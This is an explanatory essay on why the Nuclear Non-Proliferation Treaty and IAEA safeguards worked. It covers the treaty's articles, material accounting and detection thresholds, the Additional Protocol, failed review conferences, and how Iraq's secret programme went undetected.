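# Why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards succeeded, what scholars dispute about the reasons, and what could carry over to AI

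## What did the treaty ask for, and in what sense has it succeeded?

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), almost every state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise through safeguards, which involve accounting for nuclear material, monitoring it and inspecting the sites that hold it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined and later announced that it was leaving. All four now have nuclear weapons, as do the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

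Nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than American officials expected in the 1960s. Scholars still disagree about how much the treaty contributed to keeping the number low, partly because they use "success" to mean several different things.

### Fissile material and the two routes to it

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms within a tiny fraction of a second. In practice the material is either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in usable form, so a state has to make the material or get it from someone who has.

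One way to make material for a bomb is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is the slightly lighter uranium-235, which can. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 step by step, today usually with long rows of gas centrifuges spinning at very high speed. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to either level, and most of the work of reaching 90 per cent is already done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor.

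Countries obtain plutonium by reprocessing spent reactor fuel. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, which is too radioactive to handle directly. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid behind heavy shielding and extracts the plutonium chemically. Several countries have done this on an industrial scale to make new reactor fuel.

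Both routes therefore have a civilian use, and a government can own much of the equipment for a bomb without having decided to build one. The ability to build a weapon fairly quickly from that position is called nuclear latency. Because of it, the IAEA tracks nuclear material more closely than intentions. The agency measures the material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the amount from which the possibility of making a first weapon cannot be excluded, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

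### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test and no other state ever can, so India could join only by giving up its arsenal.

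The treaty's central promises are in Articles I and II. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that places under safeguards all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, anywhere on its territory or under its control. The stated purpose is to prevent diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use to make explosives. The article leaves the procedures to those agreements. It also leaves a gap by covering only peaceful activities, since a state may withdraw material from ordinary inspection for a military use other than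 explosives, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The article's second paragraph prohibits any party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. It doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing, which has left room for decades of argument over whether the right covers them. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline and no limit on arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier,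 but that the number deployed had risen from 3,912 to 4,012 (*Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*, The Korea Herald). Members without nuclear weapons regularly complain that only their side of the bargain is inspected.

Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party makes that judgment itself, but it must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. The same article gave the treaty an initial term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The treaty sets no penalty for breaking its rules and provides no court to settle disputes.

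### What forecasters expected and what happened

Kennedy (1963) made the best-known forecast in *The President's News Conference*, when a reporter asked whether there was still any hope of a nuclear test ban. He said that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the weapons.

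Twenty-five has since become the usual benchmark, though it is sometimes inflated. Knox and Squassoni (2021) give it as twenty-five *new* nuclear states within a decade, which is more than Kennedy said. Kennedy was also arguing for a treaty and describing what might happen without one. Less than five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban, so the condition his forecast assumed had already begun to change.

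Knox and Squassoni describe a more sober estimate from earlier in 1963, a US Defense Department memo that predicted eight additional nuclear powers, for a total of twelve. The memo gave reasons why other states might hold back, including cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions and moral pressure. It thus contained most of the explanations that scholars now treat as competing, five years before the NPT existed.

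The most convenient count of nuclear proliferation comes from *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017), which dates each country's nuclear decisions for use in statistical research. Since the late 1930s, some thirty-one states have at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen have launched one and ten have acquired deliverable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, built a small arsenal and dismantled it before joining the treaty in 1991. These numbers depend on judgments about when interest becomes a programme. Published summaries of the paper also disagree, with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies giving sixteen programmes instead of seventeen.

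Ten is a great success compared with Kennedy's upper figure. It is much less surprising compared with the Pentagon's forecast of twelve, although the total still hasn't reached twelve after more than sixty years. Neither comparison isolates the treaty's effect, because Bleek's count begins a generation before 1970 and includes some states that gave up their nuclear efforts before the treaty existed.

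### Three claims inside one word

People who call the treaty a success may mean that few states have nuclear weapons, that few members have cheated, or that inspectors would detect cheating. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Iraq is the standard example of a country that never became a nuclear state although detection had failed. It was an NPT member under inspection while it ran a secret weapons programme. The 1991 Gulf War, fought over Kuwait, stopped the programme, and outsiders learned only afterwards how large it had been. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from a Washington think tank, reports a later expert judgment that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

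The number of nuclear states can grow without any member violating the treaty. India, which tested a device in 1974, never signed the NPT, and neither did Israel or Pakistan. Three of the four states that have built lasting arsenals since 1968 therefore did so without violating it.

In North Korea, IAEA inspectors did much of what the treaty's designers could have hoped by helping to expose the country's nuclear programme. North Korea nevertheless announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

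Another weakness of the claim about cheating is that it depends on the claim about detection. CSIS lists five members that covertly pursued weapons-related work: Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Five is very few compared with the treaty's 191 parties, but most of those have never had the means or the wish to build a bomb. It looks less negligible compared with the seventeen states that ever launched a weapons programme. The count also includes only the cases that came to light. The IAEA largely missed the Syrian reactor at Al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007. If Israeli intelligence had missed it too, Syria might still be counted as compliant.

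Three of the rival explanations concern the number of nuclear states and could be right even if inspections were poor. On Bleek's figures, fourteen states explored a programme without launching one, and lack of demand is the most obvious reason. Seven more launched a programme but never obtained a weapon. The cost and difficulty of making fissile material should have mattered more for these states, though high costs can also discourage a government from starting. Alliances and superpower pressure could explain some cases in both groups, whether or not the states had joined the treaty.

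Whether the NPT itself restrains anyone is mainly a question about how its members behave. Sceptics answer that the states willing to sign were those with no interest in the bomb, so their good record is a selection effect, and they would have shown the same restraint without the treaty. Defenders of the inspectors make a claim about detection, which also bears on cheating if the fear of being caught keeps governments honest. Enforcement connects detection to the number of nuclear states, since reporting a violation does not prevent a bomb if nobody acts on the report.

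### Three failed conferences

News reports that describe the treaty as failing are referring to the outcomes of its review conferences, not to any of these claims. The parties hold a review conference about every five years and by custom try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed to do so in 2015, 2022 and May 2026.

The 2026 conference met for four weeks in New York. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced on 22 May that he would not put the eight-page draft to a decision because there was no consensus on it. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives the fullest account. Viet acknowledged difficulties with more than one section, but singled out a sentence in paragraph 15: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told the magazine anonymously that the United States insisted on keeping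 language about Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that an earlier passage condemning the US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities had been removed.

Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the negotiators had by then dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all mention of North Korea's programme, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which limited their arsenals until it expired in February. The remaining sentence on Iran required little more than Article II already requires of every non-nuclear-weapon state. The dispute was over naming Iran without naming the countries that had bombed it.

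The 2015 and 2022 review conferences failed in a similar way. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences cannot ignore such issues but should not focus on them.

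The final document is therefore a poor measure of restraint. Under a consensus rule, the outcome depends on the most serious current dispute and on the party least willing to compromise. Article VIII provides for the conferences but requires no document, and every obligation in Articles I to III continues whether or not the parties agree on one. Conference outcomes also haven't matched what states did afterward. South Africa, China and France all joined the treaty within two years of the 1990 conference, which ended without a consensus document. The 2000 conference produced one, and North Korea announced its withdrawal less than three years later.

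Repeated failure may still damage the treaty over time. Before the 2026 meeting, Viet warned that the treaty could lose its credibility if another one failed, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous for this regime". He could turn out to be right if governments stay in partly because they think the bargain is fair and that others take it seriously, but the evidence would be in what members do about inspections and withdrawal.

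Iran matters more on this point than the review conference's failure to agree on a document. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) notes that Iran had not let IAEA inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. In November 2026 the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that bills to leave the NPT were already registered and that parliament would pass one quickly if the country's leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

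## How do inspectors check that nuclear material is not diverted?

Article III of the NPT leaves inspection procedures to an agreement between each non-nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA. Nearly all of these agreements follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists cite as INFCIRC/153. A committee open to every IAEA member negotiated the text in 1970 and 1971. A state that signs one of these comprehensive safeguards agreements accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

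Earlier agreements covered much less. Under the system of the 1960s, whose text appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a state accepted inspection of a particular reactor or consignment, often because the supplier insisted on it. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this type. These are stricter in that they prohibit any military use of the listed items, according to a comparison the IAEA prepared for its General Conference. A comprehensive agreement prohibits only nuclear explosives. This leaves the gap for submarine fuel mentioned earlier, although a state must agree arrangements with the IAEA before using it.

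### Declarations and design checks

Within about a month after its safeguards agreement takes effect, a state sends the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material. It also sets up a national office that collects records from plant operators and passes them to the IAEA. Inspectors check this national system instead of keeping separate accounts. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel fabrication, so they do not cover uranium ore.

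The state must also describe each nuclear facility. The operator fills in a questionnaire covering the layout, the capacity, how material moves through the plant and where staff measure it. Inspectors then compare the answers with the building, preferably during construction, because concrete later hides much of the pipework. They also use this information to decide where to take measurements and install cameras, and they return during the plant's life to look for changes.

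Under the original rules, a state did not have to describe a new plant to the IAEA until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of 35 member states that supervises the agency's work, asked states to provide the information as soon as they decide to build. The newer rule, called modified Code 3.1, gives inspectors years of notice instead of months.

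A recent case in Iran shows how little inspectors know about a plant before this step. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and agreed to an immediate design check. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the agency cancelled the visit. Eight months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it was operating or whether it held nuclear material.

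### Accounts and measurements

For accounting purposes, the IAEA and the state divide each facility into one or more material balance areas. The operator records all nuclear material that enters or leaves an area, and the state reports the changes within thirty days of the end of each month. About once a year, usually while the plant is shut down, the operator also takes a physical inventory by counting, weighing and analysing all the material present.

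Inspectors verify that inventory independently. They compare serial numbers with the records, weigh containers, and use radiation detectors to estimate how much uranium-235 or plutonium is inside. For greater accuracy they take small samples, which chemists analyse at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or at a partner laboratory.

Inspectors rarely need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans and someone has emptied ten. An inspector who picks 40 cans at random and measures their contents has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. Because the operator cannot know which cans the inspector will choose, a sample of this size can deter theft from the whole store.

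The agency decides how much checking to do by reference to two targets, one for quantity and one for time. The significant quantity, introduced earlier, sets the size of loss that inspectors try to detect. The timeliness goal sets how soon they should detect it, and depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. IAEA (2022), in the *Safeguards Glossary*, gives the standard values:

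| Material | Significant quantity | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium below 20 per cent, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so at 60 per cent enrichment a significant quantity is about 42 kilograms of uranium. The times differ because separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium can go into a weapon after fairly short chemical and metallurgical work. Spent fuel first needs reprocessing, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

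Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kilograms could be enough for a weapon. The IAEA's figures allow for material lost in manufacture, so they are more defensible for a first attempt than for an experienced weapons designer. Halving the figures would make the agency's task much harder at the plants where it already struggles.

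The timeliness goals are targets for the agency's work and impose no deadline on the state, but they let the agency say when a check is late. At the end of July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium and said that verification of Iran's stock was overdue.

### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, the operator and the inspectors compare what the records imply should be in the area with what they have measured there. They use this equation:

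**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. According to its records, it should end the year with 600 kilograms. If the operator measures only 590, 10 kilograms are unaccounted for.

A 10-kilogram shortfall can arise without theft, because measurements of tanks and solutions contain errors, material sticks to the inside of pipes, and some goes out with the waste. Even a plant where nobody has diverted anything will almost never report a discrepancy of exactly zero, and in some years the figure will be negative, meaning that the plant measured more plutonium than its records show. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether a discrepancy is too large for measurement error to explain.

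At a large reprocessing plant, measurement error alone can be many times a significant quantity. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the error has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms. This means that if no plutonium is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the annual discrepancy will be within 80 kilograms of zero in about two years out of three.

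The inspectors then need a rule for raising an alarm. If they want a false alarm in no more than 5 per cent of honest years, they must set the alarm at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. A thief who took exactly 132 kilograms would still escape half the time, because the measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss must be a further 1.65 standard deviations above the alarm level. The usual detection threshold is therefore 3.3 standard deviations:

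3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Smaller thefts could escape this test. With the alarm set at 132 kilograms, removing one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Even removing 80 kilograms in a year, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure, would have only about a one-in-four chance of triggering it. To detect the loss of 8 kilograms with 95 per cent confidence from an annual balance, the plant would have to measure its plutonium with an error of about 0.03 per cent, less than a thirtieth of the error assumed in the example.

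The problem arises only at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as liquid, powder or gas. At a power reactor, the material is inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. A spent assembly from a common type of reactor contains about 5 kilograms of plutonium, so a state would have to remove two to get a significant quantity, and inspectors could see the gaps. Large reprocessing plants are rare, and Japan is the only non-nuclear-weapon state that has built one on a commercial scale.

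### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to avoid measuring the same material again at every visit. Its traditional seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians record a unique pattern of scratches inside the cap before an inspector attaches it. When the inspector brings the seal back, technicians compare the scratches with the record to see whether anyone has swapped the seal. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings photograph pools, doors and loading areas at intervals too short for anyone to move a heavy container unseen.

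If the seal is intact and the pictures show no movement, inspectors can rely on the previous measurement. This works best at storage sites and reactors, where material stays in place for months. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras.

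Reprocessing plants present a harder problem because the plutonium keeps moving. One response is to close the balance more often. In a month, the plant in the example handles about 667 kilograms of plutonium. With the same 1 per cent uncertainty, and ignoring the extra error from estimating what is still in the pipes, the detection threshold falls from 264 to 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Monthly balances would also expose a large sudden theft within weeks instead of at the end of the year.

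Frequent balances help less when material is removed slowly. Someone who takes 5 kilograms a month stays far below each month's threshold and has 60 kilograms after a year. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the whole year would be about 23 kilograms. But a badly calibrated tank gives a reading that is wrong in the same direction every month, so the errors add up, and in the worst case the annual standard deviation is again 80 kilograms.

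Defenders of safeguards at such plants argue against judging them by the balance alone. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities checked the design during construction, installed instruments that track the level and density of solutions in the tanks, and set up an on-site laboratory. A thief would have to get plutonium out of a heavily shielded building past radiation detectors and cameras, while making the tank readings look normal.

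Sceptics reply that cameras and detectors can show that something unusual happened, but not that 8 kilograms are missing. To establish that, inspectors would have to return to the accounts, which are too imprecise. The state also controls the building and its staff, and could have prepared a hidden route for removing material. A government accused on this evidence could offer an innocent explanation, and other governments might hesitate to call it a liar over a discrepancy within the range of normal error.

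Experience partly supports both sides. In 2003 Japan disclosed a shortfall of 206 kilograms at its older Tokai plant, about 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant had separated since 1977. Officials traced most of it to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the plutonium in the incoming spent fuel, but 59 kilograms remained unexplained. In 2005 the operators of Britain's THORP plant found that liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium had been leaking from a broken pipe for months. The accounts had not led them to discover the leak promptly, but all the plutonium was still inside a sealed concrete cell.

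Seals, cameras and frequent material balances make theft from a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk considerably harder, but the accounts are still not accurate enough to rule it out. A government that trusts the result is relying partly on physical barriers and the thief's risk of being caught, as well as on the accounts.

### Why the 1971 model concentrated on declared sites

The template also restricts routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in a declared facility and to the facility's records. Inspectors normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. The state may refuse individual inspectors the agency proposes.

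Inspectors' working time is also capped. For a plutonium plant, the annual maximum in person-days is 30 times the square root of the inventory or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. This gives about 2,700 person-days for the 8-tonne plant. A power reactor adds only 50 person-days to the national allowance. The formula concentrates inspections where there is the most sensitive material but provides no time for searching elsewhere.

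These limits came out of negotiations in 1970 and 1971. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries were being asked to accept inspections from which the nuclear-weapon states were exempt. They worried that inspectors would disrupt production or pass commercial secrets to competitors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) identifies similar pressures throughout the history of nuclear verification, including cost, the protection of secrets, industrial competitiveness and national sovereignty.

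Many negotiators also regarded diversion from a civilian plant as the most likely danger. The enrichment plants of the time used gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous buildings and a lot of electricity, so a secret plant seemed expensive and hard to hide. Centrifuge plants later weakened that assumption because they can be much smaller.

The template always gave the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure safeguards on *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities, not only the material a state chose to declare (quoted in IAEA 2024). But the agency had few practical means of finding material that a state had left out.

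The strongest tool was the special inspection. If the IAEA considers the information from the state and routine inspections inadequate, it may request access to more information or other places. The state has to agree, but the Board can demand access without delay if it finds the matter essential and urgent. Requesting a special inspection is a serious political step because it amounts to a public statement of suspicion. The agency asked North Korea for one in 1993. North Korea refused, and the agency has not formally demanded one since.

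The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 pushed governments to strengthen the safeguards system. IAEA (2013) reports that between 1991 and 1993 the Board asked the Director General to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Inspectors check correctness by comparing the declared stock with what is actually there. Completeness is harder to check because they have to look for signs of undeclared material or activities that may not exist.

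### What the Additional Protocol added

Some of the new measures fitted within existing agreements. Others needed more legal authority, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, to provide it. The protocol is voluntary, but once in force it binds the state just as the main agreement does.

The Additional Protocol widens a state's declaration to cover much of the industry around the nuclear material. The state must report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge rotors, and exports of specialised equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site and outline its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Analysts can then look for inconsistencies, such as a factory making centrifuge parts in a country that has declared no enrichment plant.

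The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can visit undeclared buildings on a nuclear site with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection, and other places generally with 24 hours' notice. If the IAEA wants to investigate an inconsistency, it normally gives the state a chance to explain first. The state may cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect commercial and security secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve.

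During these visits inspectors can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Enrichment and reprocessing release particles too small to see, and even careful cleaning seldom removes them all. A laboratory can isolate single particles and measure their uranium isotopes. If a state has declared enrichment up to 5 per cent and a particle is 30 per cent uranium-235, the state has to explain the discrepancy, although the particle might have arrived on imported equipment. The IAEA also takes such samples at places it can already enter under a comprehensive agreement, so the protocol mainly adds more places where inspectors can sample.

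Choosing where to look remains difficult. The IAEA studies satellite images, trade information and scientific publications, but has no spies. Baker emphasises the voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. He also notes that investigating a suspect site is much easier politically under the protocol than through a special inspection. Inspectors can ask for access as part of their ordinary work, without starting a diplomatic crisis.

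The wider information led the IAEA to plan its work for each country as a whole instead of applying the same checklist to every facility of a given type. Its analysts identify the ways a particular state could obtain weapons material, then concentrate on the most plausible ones. Some member states, notably Russia, objected that this gave officials too much discretion and might bring in biased intelligence. After governments asked for clarification, the agency issued *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2014), which described the approach as within the existing legal framework.

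### Who applies the protocol, and what the IAEA concludes

As of 30 June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, and 138 of them also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2025). Guinea and Somalia brought both into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), raising the number of states with both to at least 140.

Important countries with no protocol in force in mid-2025 included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency, and Brazil, which enriches uranium, has resisted further obligations while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the NPT. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it for two periods without ratifying it, but stopped in 2021.

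Most of the other states without a protocol have little nuclear activity. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024. Only four non-nuclear-armed states then lacked a comprehensive agreement: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. Two of the four now have one.

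A comprehensive agreement doesn't always bring regular inspections. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the agreement's procedures. The original text of the protocol left the IAEA almost unable to check whether a state still qualified, so the agency's Board tightened it in 2005. In 2023 the IAEA counted 100 states with a protocol, 21 of which still used the original text. The European Union observed in June 2026 that the IAEA cannot draw a safeguards conclusion for states that keep the original text.

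For other states, the IAEA draws a conclusion each year and reports it to the Board. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency can draw it only for a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and only after finding no sign of diversion from declared stocks or of undeclared material or activities. If a state has no protocol, or the agency has not finished this evaluation, it concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

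A favourable annual conclusion about Brazil or Egypt therefore gives less assurance than one about Japan. For 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, and the European Union noted that the agency was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements. The total was also 75 in 2024, so wider use of the protocol produced no net increase in 2025. Even the broader conclusion is a judgment based on an absence of warning signs, since no inspection could prove that a large country has no hidden workshop.

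The agency can also withhold a conclusion. The European Union reported that in 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. According to IAEA (2026), the agency warned Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted the material. Ukraine received the narrower conclusion about declared material, but not the broader one, because Russia's war had prevented inspectors from verifying some of Ukraine's material. The agency found nothing there that suggested a proliferation concern.

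### Inspectors and money

The IAEA, a fairly small organisation, does this work with a core inspection force that it puts at just over 275 people. The IAEA reports that in 2023 they and their colleagues spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, an average of between four and five days each. The agency's regular budget for verification was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, and governments also contributed money, equipment and expert help voluntarily.

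The IAEA increasingly uses information gathered from a distance. It acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023 and, according to Xinhua, more than 2,800 in 2025, while the number of field verifications fell slightly to just under 3,000. Inspectors can use images to decide where to go, but images seldom replace a visit. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It also saw activity at the bombed enrichment plants of Natanz and Fordow, but without access it could not confirm what the activity was.

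### From the inspector to the Security Council

When an inspector finds a discrepancy, the agency first asks the state to explain it, and may repeat a measurement, take more samples or request another visit. These steps resolve most discrepancies, because clerical mistakes and faulty instruments are common. If the state's answers leave the discrepancy unexplained, the safeguards department takes it to the Director General, who reports it to the Board of Governors.

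The Board decides what the finding means in law. Under the template, it can act if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It doesn't have to establish that a state has diverted material or is building a bomb, so a government cannot protect itself simply by withholding evidence. The Board can also find that a state has failed to comply with its agreement, as it did with Iran on 12 June 2025.

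The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, requires the Board to report a state's non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and to call on the state to remedy it. The Statute sets no deadline for the report. The Board normally decides by majority vote, with no vetoes, but its members are political representatives of governments, which sometimes prefer to give diplomacy more time. The Director General can also send a report to the Board and the Security Council at the same time, as happened with the February 2026 report on Iran.

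The agency can impose few penalties itself. Its Board can cut off technical assistance to a state and ask for the return of material and equipment supplied through the agency. The Board can also recommend that the state lose its membership rights, but that takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where every IAEA member has a seat. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there.

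## Did inspections catch the secret programmes?

Defenders of the IAEA often say that no state has made a nuclear weapon while under comprehensive safeguards. Baker finds no exception, although seven NPT members without nuclear weapons have pursued them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. North Korea is the doubtful case, because the CIA told the US Congress in 2002 that the country already had one or possibly two weapons. Scholars usually date its arsenal from its 2006 test, after it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

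Even without that doubt, inspectors would not deserve credit for every weapons programme that ended without a bomb, because war, incompetence and changes of policy also stop them. To judge the inspectors, we need to know what each country hid, where, for how long, and who found it.

### Iraq before and after the Gulf War

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s, and inspectors regularly checked its research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, says the IAEA rated Iraq's cooperation "exemplary". That was true at the places the inspectors visited, but Iraq was working on a bomb elsewhere, including in buildings next to the declared ones. Its main effort used large magnets to separate uranium isotopes, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then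 abandoned. A second team was building centrifuges with European help.

Foreign intelligence services knew part of this. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who inspected Iraq, South Africa and Libya for the IAEA, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Western agencies had followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases for years and that European newspapers had discussed them. The United States also knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate, and bombed it on the third night of the 1991 air campaign. The IAEA did not know. But Western agencies had largely missed the magnet programme, and they learned of one centrifuge site, al Furat, only because Iraq named it by mistake.

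How long inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme depends on when it began. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a Washington think tank, counts almost two decades from the 1970s. *Revisiting Osirak*, by the Norwegian political scientist Braut-Hegghammer, uses newer Iraqi sources and dates the covert programme from Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor. Even by that dating, inspectors missed it for a decade. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

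Safeguards did cover the one stock that might have given Iraq a bomb sooner, the highly enriched uranium in its reactor fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly prepared to extract that uranium, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed. Inspectors checked the fuel in November and found all of it in place. The bombing in January 1991 ended the plan, which Iraq admitted only in 1995. Iraq at least prepared to divert the uranium, though Baker writes that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards.

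After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq and question anyone. Iraq still tried to mislead them. David Kay, who led some of the early inspections, says in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* that Iraq's first declaration, on 19 April 1991, denied having any banned nuclear material. Eight days later, Iraq acknowledged only a peaceful research programme and what the IAEA had known about before the war. Kelley says inspectors found tonnes of undeclared material within weeks.

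That September the inspectors raided two office buildings that US intelligence had identified. Iraqi officials took back the papers from the first, and at the second kept the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the documents. Two progress reports on the weapons programme guided inspections for years. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995.

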